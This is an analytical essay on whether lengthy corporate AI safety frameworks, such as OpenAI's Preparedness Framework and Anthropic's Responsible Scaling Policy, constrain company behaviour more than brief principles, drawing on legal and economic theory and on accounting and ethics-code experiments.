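# Do detailed corporate AI safety frameworks constrain behavior more than brief principles?

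## The range of AI safety commitments and what it means for one to bind

AI safety commitments are public statements by AI companies about what they will or will not do to keep their systems from causing serious harm. Most are voluntary. Some state general aims in a page, while others run to twenty pages and tie specific safeguards to specific levels of capability. The longer kind has become common. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. It is an open question whether the added detail changes what companies do.

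Brief principles are short statements of aims or limits, with little or no procedure for applying them. A safety framework is a long company document that sets capability thresholds, safeguards and decision procedures for severe AI risks. A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

### The documents

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a standard example of brief principles. It consists mostly of aims, such as spreading the benefits of AI widely and doing the research needed to make it safe, but it also contains an unusual promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.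 Google's AI Principles, also from 2018, similarly list objectives, followed by applications, including weapons, that Google undertook not to pursue. In April 2026, OpenAI added a second statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which its chief executive set out five principles, from "democratization" to "adaptability". The Charter remains on the company's website.

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it many times since. Version 3.4 of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024 and calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

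Two sets of joint commitments fall between these ends. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed at the White House to test models before release, protect them from theft and help users recognize AI-generated content. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the second set at a summit in Seoul. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below them. The wording of that last commitment is strict, but each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and so largely decides how much the commitment restricts it.

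| Document | Issued by | Date | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | OpenAI | 2018 | 430 words |
| Seoul commitments | Governments and companies jointly | 2024 | 800 words |
| *Our principles* | Altman, for OpenAI | April 2026 | 1,100 words |
| *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 9,000 words, 21 pages |
| *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 9,500 words, 21 pages |

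The longest of these documents is about twenty-two times the length of the shortest, though the page counts make the frameworks seem a little more substantial than they are. Nearly four of Anthropic's pages list past changes, and six of OpenAI's give examples of safeguards it might use.

### How an if-then commitment works

The main device in a safety framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a threshold, named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which it calls High, is reached when a model can give a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then requires security controls against theft and, before any release outside the company, safeguards against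 misuse. The misuse safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, or limiting access to trusted customers.

People inside OpenAI decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and, later, whether its safeguards are good enough; a test score does not trigger a safeguard by itself. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that indicate a model may have crossed the threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel judges whether the model has crossed the threshold by looking at all the evidence, not only the scores, and it can ask for deeper testing. If the panel decides the model has crossed it, the panel reviews a second report on the planned safeguards and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the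 final decision, and the same leadership appoints the panel. A committee of the board can review the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

At the higher Critical level, OpenAI makes a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release when the required safeguards are not ready. OpenAI is to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The first such case came in September 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's original policy also had a pause commitment. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

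### Length, specificity and strictness

AI safety commitments vary in length, specificity and strictness. Specificity is how far a commitment's wording lets an outsider tell whether the company kept it, and strictness is how much keeping it requires of the company. A commitment can be high on any one of these and low on the others, so a long document may require little of the company.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a short, exact promise to write an internal report on how long it should retain customer data for safety purposes. Within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either publish a new goal on the subject or announce that there would be none. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), staff completed the report on March 29, and on May 5 the company announced that it would not set a new goal because a larger project on data retention was already under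 way. Anyone can check from these dates that Anthropic met its deadline. The promise was also very lenient, because Anthropic could satisfy it by announcing that it would not set a goal.

OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival is nearly the reverse. It is one sentence long and extremely strict, since keeping it could require the company to give up its whole competitive position. But OpenAI did not settle who would judge whether a rival was "value-aligned", or how close to AGI the rival would have to be. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and offered only a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It is hard to see how an outsider could show that OpenAI had broken this promise.

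The central test of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is an example of a long but vague promise. A model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm fairly exactly, as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it attaches no probability or level of confidence to "sufficiently". The six pages of example safeguards don't settle what counts as sufficient, because OpenAI warns readers not to take them as a definitive checklist. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by a site that follows the safety practices of AI companies, calls the new version clearly better than the old one, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism seems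 right about the safeguards, but it is less fair to the thresholds and reporting steps, which are much more definite.

Short statements also do not become more exact as they get longer. *Our principles* is more than twice as long as the Charter but contains less that anyone could check. It contains no pledge to assist a rival, only Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

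Strictness can also vary widely within one document. The central table in Anthropic's current policy lists what the company plans to do at each threshold in one column and what the whole industry ought to do in another. The industry column is much more demanding, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following it unilaterally. The policy does contain exact duties, such as publishing a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, but most are procedural. An earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opened with a one-sentence commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The nearest equivalents in the current policy depend on what competitors do. For example, Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has or will soon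 have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

### What it means for a commitment to bind

A commitment binds when it makes a company do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done, whether or not the commitment has legal force. If a company promises to run tests it was going to run anyway, the promise does not bind it. A company that misses a deadline by a week may still have hurried because of the deadline, in which case the promise bound it to some extent. A commitment can also bind long before a model reaches any threshold, if it leads managers to move staff and money onto safeguards early. Anthropic makes this claim about its own policy, which it says was a "forcing function" for difficult work.

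When a commitment becomes burdensome, a company has roughly four options. It can comply anyway. It can break the commitment openly while leaving the text unchanged. It can reinterpret the text, or the test results that trigger the commitment, so that the commitment requires less. Or it can revise the text.

A review of the policy's first year, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of updates, contains small examples of the last three. The original policy called for tests of model capability every three months, and in 2024 the company finished a round three days late, a minor breach that Anthropic itself disclosed. In the same round, Anthropic replaced the tests of autonomy that the policy had specified. The policy could be read as requiring a formal change to its text for such a switch, but Anthropic made the switch without one, acting on the less demanding interpretation. The company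 then revised the policy, clarifying the ambiguous wording and extending the testing interval to six months. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk, and said it lengthened the interval because rushing makes the tests worse. That may well be true, but a company that wanted less demanding obligations would make the same change and could give the same reason.

The timing of a revision does not always settle the question either. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This looks like a company moving a threshold as its model approaches it, but OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

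Some frameworks contain an escape clause that lets the company lower its safeguards in stated circumstances. OpenAI's lets it reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. A company that uses such a clause still complies with its framework. The safeguards it drops no longer bind it, but the clause's conditions still might.

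### Why follow-through is hard to measure

Companies write their own safety commitments, which makes it hard to learn what detailed frameworks do by comparing companies that have them with companies that have brief principles. Leaders who worry about catastrophic risk will probably write a stricter framework and also run a more cautious company, so finding the two together would reveal little about the framework's effect. Companies also don't divide neatly into those with principles and those with frameworks. OpenAI has the Charter, Altman's principles and the *Preparedness Framework*, and in May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). If OpenAI delays a model, the delay could be due to any of these documents or to none of them.

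Counting kept promises overstates how much commitments constrain a company when the promises are easy to keep. One of Anthropic's goals for 2026 was to train its Claude models in line with the public document describing how it wants them to behave. The goal ran to several hundred words, and Anthropic said when setting it that its existing practices were already fairly similar. By October it had done most of what it had described. It had also stopped routinely running the one new check on its training data, which had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and had retired the goal. Most of this goal would count as kept, although Anthropic's conduct seems to have changed little.

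Much of the relevant conduct is also out of public view. Anthropic gives the full text of its risk reports, such as its August *Risk Report* (2026), to at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. OpenAI also allows itself to redact or summarize what it discloses about tests and safeguards. Outsiders would seldom find out if a company quietly broke a commitment.

Outsiders can more easily tell that a company has broken a promise when the promise is precise. They can know that Anthropic's tests were three days late only because Anthropic had specified an interval. OpenAI's Charter pledge to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity sets no such deadline. A simple count of broken promises will therefore tend to make precise documents look worse than vague ones, whatever their effect on behavior.

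Even a large and costly action can be hard to attribute to a commitment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported at the end of November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy had said that the company would strongly consider pausing in cases that its commitments do not cover. If Anthropic would have paused without the policy, the pause is not evidence that the policy binds.

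## What theories of rules, contracts and credible promises predict

We can seldom tell from a company's conduct alone whether a commitment constrained it, so it helps to know in advance what pattern to look for. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied the same problem in areas such as tax law, monetary policy and trade agreements. They disagree about whether exact wording makes a promise harder or easier to evade. Several suggest that detail matters less than who interprets the promise and who can change it.

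### Rules and standards

A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what conduct is allowed. A standard, such as a ban on reckless driving, leaves a court to decide afterwards whether particular conduct was acceptable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the economic costs of the two. Rules usually take more work to write, because the lawmaker has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards usually take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. Fixing the content in advance is therefore most worthwhile when the same question will come up often, since the lawmaker does the work once and many people use the result. Kaplow also argued that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to act on its content than on that of a standard, which gets its content only after they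 have acted.

This reasoning supports detailed rules for some of an AI company's decisions but not others. A large company makes thousands of small decisions about testing, access and security, and its engineers will find a written procedure easier to follow than a general aim such as avoiding harm. But the company decides only occasionally whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and each case may be new. Exact rules for a capability that nobody has yet seen take a lot of work to write and may turn out to be wrong. On these grounds alone, a standard could be the better choice for those decisions.

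Kaplow distinguished how much detail a law contains from when someone supplies that detail, and returned to the distinction in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A long document can therefore still contain standards. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is a standard because nobody settles what it means until there is a particular model to judge. In Kaplow's analysis, an adjudicator applies the standard to past conduct. If the company judges its own conduct, it has much less reason to be careful beforehand.

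### Why a company might abandon a sound plan

A company can make a promise sincerely and still find, when the time comes, that breaking it looks best. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how it happens to governments. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it will not build dams there. People know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build anyway and the government then builds the dams.

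In a model with two periods, the government's later policy (π₂) affects people's earlier decisions (x₁), because people anticipate it. X₁ and X₂ stand for the way people's decisions in each period respond to policy, and S for the welfare of society. A government that plans in advance takes the following term into account:

∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much the expected policy changes early decisions, and the bracket is how much those decisions matter to society, both directly and through their effect on what people do later. A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy ignores the whole term, because people have already made their early decisions. Unless one of the factors is zero, its choice will generally differ from the one it would have made in advance.

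An AI company's commitment to pause raises a parallel problem. Researchers may join the company, and legislators may hold off on regulation, partly because they expect it to pause if its safeguards are not ready. By the time a model reaches the threshold, they have already acted. The company then gains nothing more from them by pausing, unless it needs their trust again, while the drawbacks of pausing are immediate. If nobody relied on the promise, this problem does not arise, but the promise also achieves little.

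In *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains their Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stressed that a government can have reason to abandon its plan even without a conflict of interest with its citizens or an unforeseen shock. AI companies face both, so they have additional reasons to abandon a plan.

Kydland and Prescott preferred rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggested making rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. Their argument supports exact rules but hardly supports long ones. A long framework that a company can amend whenever it likes lacks both the simplicity and the stability they wanted. According to the Academy, their research lay behind the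 central bank reforms of the 1990s, which arguably helped keep inflation low.

### What makes a promise credible

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. The man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he won't pay more. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

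Schelling noted that the seller could undo this arrangement by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. He suggested betting with many people, since bringing them all into the negotiation might cost too much. When an AI company has written its own framework, its leaders can usually release the company from it without negotiating, by approving a new version.

Reputation can replace the bet, and Schelling thought it was sometimes the only means available. But this works only if outsiders know what was promised and can observe the outcome. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for specificity, since a company can hardly stake its reputation on a promise if nobody can tell whether it kept it. It is just as much an argument for disclosure, because an exact threshold does little for a company's credibility if the company keeps the test results to itself.

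Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observed that credible commitments between businesses appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialized investments and involve reciprocal acts that safeguard the relationship. The "hostages" in his subtitle are things of value that a party stands to lose if it lets the other down. Safety frameworks mostly lack this reciprocity, since a company publishes one on its own and nobody gives anything in exchange. The point about investment applies better, because a company that has already built secure facilities and hired a safeguards team has less left to spend when a model reaches the threshold.

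### Precision, obligation and delegation

International agreements closely parallel voluntary AI commitments, because states also write their own promises and usually face no central enforcer. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) described such agreements along three dimensions that can vary independently. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision, which is nearly the same as specificity, is how unambiguously the rule defines the required conduct. Delegation is how far the parties have given a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rule. Abbott and colleagues treated a rule's strictness as separate from all three.

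The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on substances that damage the ozone layer, is precise and legally binding but delegates little authority. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, uses vague terms such as "conspiracies in restraint of trade", but courts have built an increasingly exact body of precedent from it. A voluntary AI safety framework most resembles the third example, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a security agreement between Cold War rivals that was moderately precise, explicitly not binding, and gave little authority to third parties.

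A vague rule can constrain behavior more than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues gave the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below normal. That instruction slows them to 40, while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing. The example depends on the drivers' good faith and on a lenient limit. For most rules, they expected vague wording to invite self-interested interpretation unless a third party has the authority to interpret it. That authority is often missing in international relations, where states interpret the vague rules that govern them, and AI companies are in much the same position.

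Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, emphasized that states and firms often prefer agreements that are less precise, less binding or less subject to outside judgment, and that such agreements have advantages. Likewise, a company that would never publish an exact promise might publish a vague one. It is therefore fairer to compare some brief principles with no promise at all than with a detailed framework.

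### Creative compliance

Exact wording can also make a rule easier to get around, as tax lawyers know well. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, used the term creative compliance for conduct that meets the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. She drew on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia, and argued that creative compliance works particularly well where definitions and thresholds are rigid.

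One of her examples is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled the composition of its board. A parent that wanted to hide a risky venture could take 50% of the shares and give its bank the other 50%. Each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had twice as many votes. The parent therefore controlled every decision, but the venture didn't legally count as its subsidiary. In 1989 Parliament replaced the definition with a broader one based on actual dominance.

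Companies could exploit a capability threshold in similar ways. If a framework required safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a certain test, a company could stop training at 79%, or release two models that were dangerous only in combination. Regulators have responded to creative compliance by moving from detailed rules towards broad principles, and by looking at the substance of a transaction instead of its legal form. This is the best case for brief principles in the literature, but it comes from fields where a regulator can contest a company's reading in court. McBarnet noted that creative compliance often succeeds because nobody challenges it. Without a regulator or a court, a company could interpret a principle however it liked.

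Creative compliance also takes money and legal work, which a company will spend only if openly breaking the rules would harm it. If AI companies argue over the exact terms of their frameworks, that is some evidence that the frameworks constrain them.

### When an escape clause helps

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argued that an escape clause can make an agreement last. In its model, two countries negotiate a trade agreement and then choose their trade barriers over many periods. In each period, domestic industries may unexpectedly press for more protection. Without an escape clause, a government under intense pressure breaks the agreement and the other side retaliates, which may end the agreement. With a clause, the government raises barriers for a while, accepts an agreed penalty, and returns to cooperation with its reputation intact.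 The other side tolerates this because it may need the clause itself.

How well an escape clause works depends on the penalty for using it. If the penalty is too low, countries use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a country that suffers a severe shock will abandon the agreement. World trade rules contain several such clauses with different penalties. A country that uses the main one must negotiate compensation or face equivalent retaliation. Anti-dumping complaints, which accuse a foreign exporter of unfair pricing, don't require compensation, so they serve as a substitute with a lower penalty.

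How much an escape clause constrains also depends on who decides whether its conditions are met. Abbott and colleagues contrasted the European Convention on Human Rights, where a court supervises exceptions, with arms control treaties that let each state judge for itself whether "extraordinary events" justify withdrawal. Most escape clauses in AI frameworks similarly let the company judge for itself.

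The trade model also fits AI imperfectly because its shocks are temporary and a country can lower its barriers again. Competition between AI companies may be permanent, so a clause that allowed weaker safeguards whenever a rival had them could stay in use indefinitely. A company also cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it.

### A simple cost model

These ideas fit into a simple model of one company and one commitment. The company can comply, or it can avoid complying by open breach, reinterpretation or revision. The expected cost of open breach is the chance of detection times the penalty. Reinterpretation costs whatever embarrassment or legal effort it takes to defend a convenient reading, and revision costs whatever it takes to get a new text approved and explained. The company complies only if

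cost of compliance < the smallest of (chance of detection × penalty, cost of reinterpretation, cost of revision).

Suppose compliance costs 100, perhaps in revenue lost to a delayed release. The numbers are invented only to show how the parts interact.

| Commitment | Open breach | Reinterpretation | Revision | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief principle | 20 | 5 | 10 | Reinterprets |
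| Detailed clause | 160 | 60 | 15 | Revises |
| Detailed clause, hard to revise | 160 | 60 | 150 | Reinterprets |
| Detailed clause, hard to revise, with an outside judge | 160 | 150 | 150 | Complies |
| Short exact promise, hard to revise | 160 | 120 | 150 | Complies |

Detailed wording raises the expected cost of open breach from 20 to 160. If the penalty is 200 in both cases, for instance, the chance of detection rises from 10% to 80%. But the company uses the cheapest way to avoid complying, and the cost of that rises only from 5 to 15. The detailed clause would therefore make the company accept a burden of 10, and the brief principle would not, but neither would make it accept a burden of 100.

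Making the clause hard to revise raises the lowest cost of escaping it to 60, which is still too low to make the company comply. The company instead disputes what the clause means or whether the test results trigger it. Adding an outside judge removes that option, and the company complies. A judge alone would not have changed the outcome, because the company would have revised the clause at a cost of 15.

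A short, exact promise works without a judge because it leaves little to argue about. "We will not release this model before June 1" has few terms that a company could reinterpret. But the promise also depends on being expensive to revise. If the company could change the date at little cost, it would.

An escape clause lets the company suspend a commitment temporarily, at a price it sets in advance. Suppose a crisis raises the cost of complying with the clause that has an outside judge from 100 to 200. Without an escape clause, the company would reinterpret or revise that clause for 150, possibly permanently. If it could suspend the clause for 130, it would do that instead and comply again when the cost fell back to 100. A price of 50 would be too low, because the company would then use the escape clause even in normal times.

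The model omits some things that probably matter a good deal. Employees may follow a safety policy because they believe in it, or threaten to resign if managers ignore it, and a brief principle could inspire that loyalty as well as a long framework could. The penalty for breach captures only part of the effect on reputation, since a company known for keeping its word could damage it by any of the three ways out, including a revision that looks opportunistic. Most awkwardly, the model treats every revision as an evasion, although a company that discovers its threshold was badly designed ought to change it.

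### What the evidence should show

If the theoretical model is roughly right, companies with detailed frameworks should seldom break them openly. They should instead revise them shortly before compliance becomes expensive, mostly to weaken the requirements. If companies revise mainly because they have learned more, they should tighten requirements about as often as they loosen them. Timing is less reliable for telling these explanations apart, because companies also learn most about a threshold when an AI model is close to it.

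A framework's length should predict little about how much it constrains behavior, once one accounts for how specific it is and how hard it is to revise. Short promises with dates should hold about as well as detailed clauses of equal strictness, provided the company cannot easily move the date. Exact wording should help more in laboratory experiments, where participants usually cannot rewrite the rules, than in a company that can.

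When companies find their commitments hard to change, disputes should shift to definitions and test results. Outside review should make the most difference in those cases. Climate pledges and privacy policies allow a comparison because outside enforcement against companies that break them varies widely.

A company that kept a vague, expensive promise when nobody outside could check would be the hardest case for this account to explain. The reason would probably be loyal staff or sincere leaders, and brief principles might then affect companies more than their wording suggests.

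## Experiments that compare detailed and brief rules

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which AI company staff apply a detailed framework and a brief principle to the same decision. The closest studies come from accounting, where researchers have varied how precise a standard is and asked finance executives to apply it. Other experiments test whether brief moral statements change behavior, and whether rigid contracts and if-then plans work better than looser ones.

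### Precise and vague accounting standards

American accounting standards rely heavily on exact thresholds, while international standards leave more to judgment. Most of the experiments use the old standards on leases. A company had to record a capital lease on its balance sheet as an asset and a debt, but could leave an operating lease off, so executives who want their company to look healthier usually prefer an operating lease. The American standard classified a lease as a capital lease if it lasted at least 75% of the asset's expected useful life, while the international standard required it to last for the "major part" of that life.

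Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers. The officers were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in a way that flatters the company's results, when they applied the vaguer standard. They also agreed with each other more, even though consistency is one of the main arguments for exact rules. The sample included nearly 100 American executives, according to *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), an article from the economic consultancy Brattle. The proposed explanation is that an executive who complies with an exact rule has a ready defense, while one who relies on a convenient reading of a vague phrase such as "major part" may have to justify it to an auditor or regulator.

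*Effects of the Type of Accounting Standards and Motivation* reports a similar result from an experiment with 96 senior accounting students. Students with a motive to report aggressively did so more under the exact standard.

A later experiment makes the evidence less clear. In *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, Hunter, Rose and colleagues partly replicated the lease study with 135 experienced finance staff from the United States and Bangladesh, more than half of them chief financial officers. Each participant played the controller of a company that was about to fall just short of its forecast earnings. Calling a new lease an operating lease would close the gap. The lease ran for seven years with an option to renew for an eighth. Participants first had to judge whether the renewal price was low enough for the eighth year to count, so the 75% rule left room for interpretation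 even though its threshold was fixed.

The researchers also varied how the company paid its executives. Half the participants read that executives received stock they could sell at any time, and the other half read that executives received stock they had to hold for at least five years. Participants then rated how they would classify the lease, from 1 (definitely operating) to 10 (definitely capital), so a higher score means less aggressive reporting. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the share of participants who answered 6 or more, calculated from the regression that Hunter and colleagues report.

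| Executives' stock | "Major part" standard | 75% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Can be sold at any time | 6.93 (66%) | 5.60 (46%) |
| Must be held for five years or more | 5.09 (38%) | 6.39 (58%) |

Averaged over both kinds of pay, the wording made almost no difference (6.05 for the vague standard and 5.99 for the exact rule). When executives could sell their stock immediately, the vague standard produced less aggressive reporting, as it had in the earlier study, by about 0.4 standard deviations. When they had to hold it, the exact rule produced less aggressive reporting, by nearly as much. The reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but with about 35 people in each group, neither gap would be significant alone in a conventional two-sided test. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the effect of wording depends on incentives than that either wording works better under a particular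 kind of pay.

Hunter and colleagues suggest that long-term pay makes staff worry less about auditors and more about pleasing superiors who want debts kept off the balance sheet for years, and that a vague standard gives staff the freedom to keep them off. Their evidence is mixed. Concern about reporting the true economic substance of the lease explained part of the change under the vague standard. Concern about regulators explained none of it, although Agoglia and colleagues had found that it mattered. If the explanation is right, it could also apply to AI companies. An employee who thinks the company must stay at the frontier to achieve its mission has a long-term reason to interpret a vague safety standard loosely.

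Exact wording helped in only one of the two pay conditions, and not on average. This fits poorly with the idea that it should help most in the laboratory, where participants can't rewrite the rules. However, auditors and regulators can challenge a convenient reading of a vague standard, as in the fields McBarnet studied, and voluntary AI commitments usually lack that check.

### Wording, strictness and who does the checking

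The lease experiments also don't fully separate specificity from strictness. Participants who had used the vague standard told Hunter and colleagues that "major part" meant 63% on average. That is stricter than the 75% rule because it would turn shorter leases into capital leases, so some of the apparent benefit of vague wording could come from a more demanding threshold. The results didn't change when the researchers controlled statistically for each person's answer. When they repeated the analysis using only the 26 of 67 participants in the vague condition who put the figure between 70% and 80%, the pattern was similar but weaker (p < 0.11), as one would expect with so few people.

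The difference between rules and principles also depends on how clear the evidence is. In an experiment by Peytcheva that Hunter and colleagues describe, participants had a financial incentive to classify the animal in a photograph as a rabbit instead of a duck. When the photograph was fairly clear, it made no difference whether they had rules or principles. When it was ambiguous, those with principles were less likely to give the profitable answer than those with rules. The task is artificial, but the ambiguous version resembles the hard cases for a safety framework, in which test results leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. An exact threshold doesn't remove that ambiguity, and people may feel more comfortable exploiting it when they can point to a rule.

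Two experiments produced conflicting results on which kind of standard benefits most from oversight. Agoglia and colleagues varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the part of its board that oversees financial reporting. A strong committee made chief financial officers less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the vague one. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, varied the auditor instead. They asked experienced financial managers how they would report a lease, and told them that the auditor was oriented towards principles, rules or the client. The type of auditor made no difference under the rules-based standard, but under the principles-based one, managers were least likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet when the auditor was oriented towards principles.

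These findings are partly compatible, because a strong committee differs from a principles-minded auditor. If executives were already cautious under the vague standard, a stronger committee could improve little. But Jamal and Tan's result suggests that this caution depends on who will judge the decision. An auditor who mainly wants to keep the client happy gives managers little reason to avoid interpreting the standard in their own favor. At many AI companies, people appointed by the company's own leaders interpret its framework, so the client-oriented auditor may be the closer comparison.

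These experiments ask executives to classify an existing transaction, but in practice executives can also design the transaction to get the classification they want. For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms, who described 515 occasions when they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings. Managers were more likely to structure transactions around the standards when those standards were precise, and more likely to try to manage earnings without structuring transactions when the standards were imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in either case.

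This pattern is what one would expect if managers choose the easiest way around each kind of standard. More precise standards changed how managers evaded them but did not clearly reduce the amount of evasion. The survey has weaknesses, since it relied on auditors' memories and could include only attempts they had noticed. Auditors may also remember a transaction that carefully meets the letter of a rule more easily than an optimistic estimate.

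### Moral reminders and codes of ethics

Brief principles might instead work by reminding people of values they already hold. The best-known evidence for this was an experiment that Mazar, Amir and Ariely published in 2008. Participants first tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. They then had a few minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10. Some kept their worksheets, so they could exaggerate how many puzzles they had solved. Among these participants, the book group reported solving 4.22 puzzles on average and the Commandments group 2.77, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. Recalling the Commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

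Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) did not reproduce this result when they repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories for *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. They followed a plan published in advance and approved by the original researchers. The main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 of the laboratories, compared with 229 participants in the original. Students who could cheat reported solving 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books (95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). This difference, 0.04 standard deviations, was in the opposite direction to the original effect. Results varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance, and more religious samples did not show a larger benefit.

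The replication is a weaker test of moral reminders than its sample size suggests. Students in the book group who could cheat reported only 0.15 more puzzles than those who couldn't, compared with 1.16 more in the original study, so there was apparently very little cheating for a reminder to prevent. Perhaps the reward was too small, since only two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 for each puzzle. The replication still removes the main reason for thinking that a brief moral statement has a large effect on honesty, but it provides little evidence about people who are strongly tempted.

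Professional codes of ethics are closer to what AI companies publish. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen half, the control group, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other half read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text. Because the control group read a brief principle, the experiment comes close to comparing brief and detailed guidance.

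Participants then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", in 11 situations drawn mainly from online forums for programmers, earlier research and real scandals. The groups' answers did not differ statistically significantly in any situation, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to make cars pass pollution tests that they would otherwise fail. Of the professionals who saw the code, 21 of 49 said they would write such software, compared with 21 of 56 in the control group.

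These numbers rule out a large improvement but not a moderate one, because the margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is roughly 19 percentage points. In some of the other situations, nearly everyone agreed, so a code could change little. For example, only one of the 63 students would have copied confidential work onto a personal drive to continue it at home. McNamara and colleagues also noted that, in other fields, six earlier studies had found fewer unethical choices when a code was present and two had found no significant effect. They had adapted their method from one of those two.

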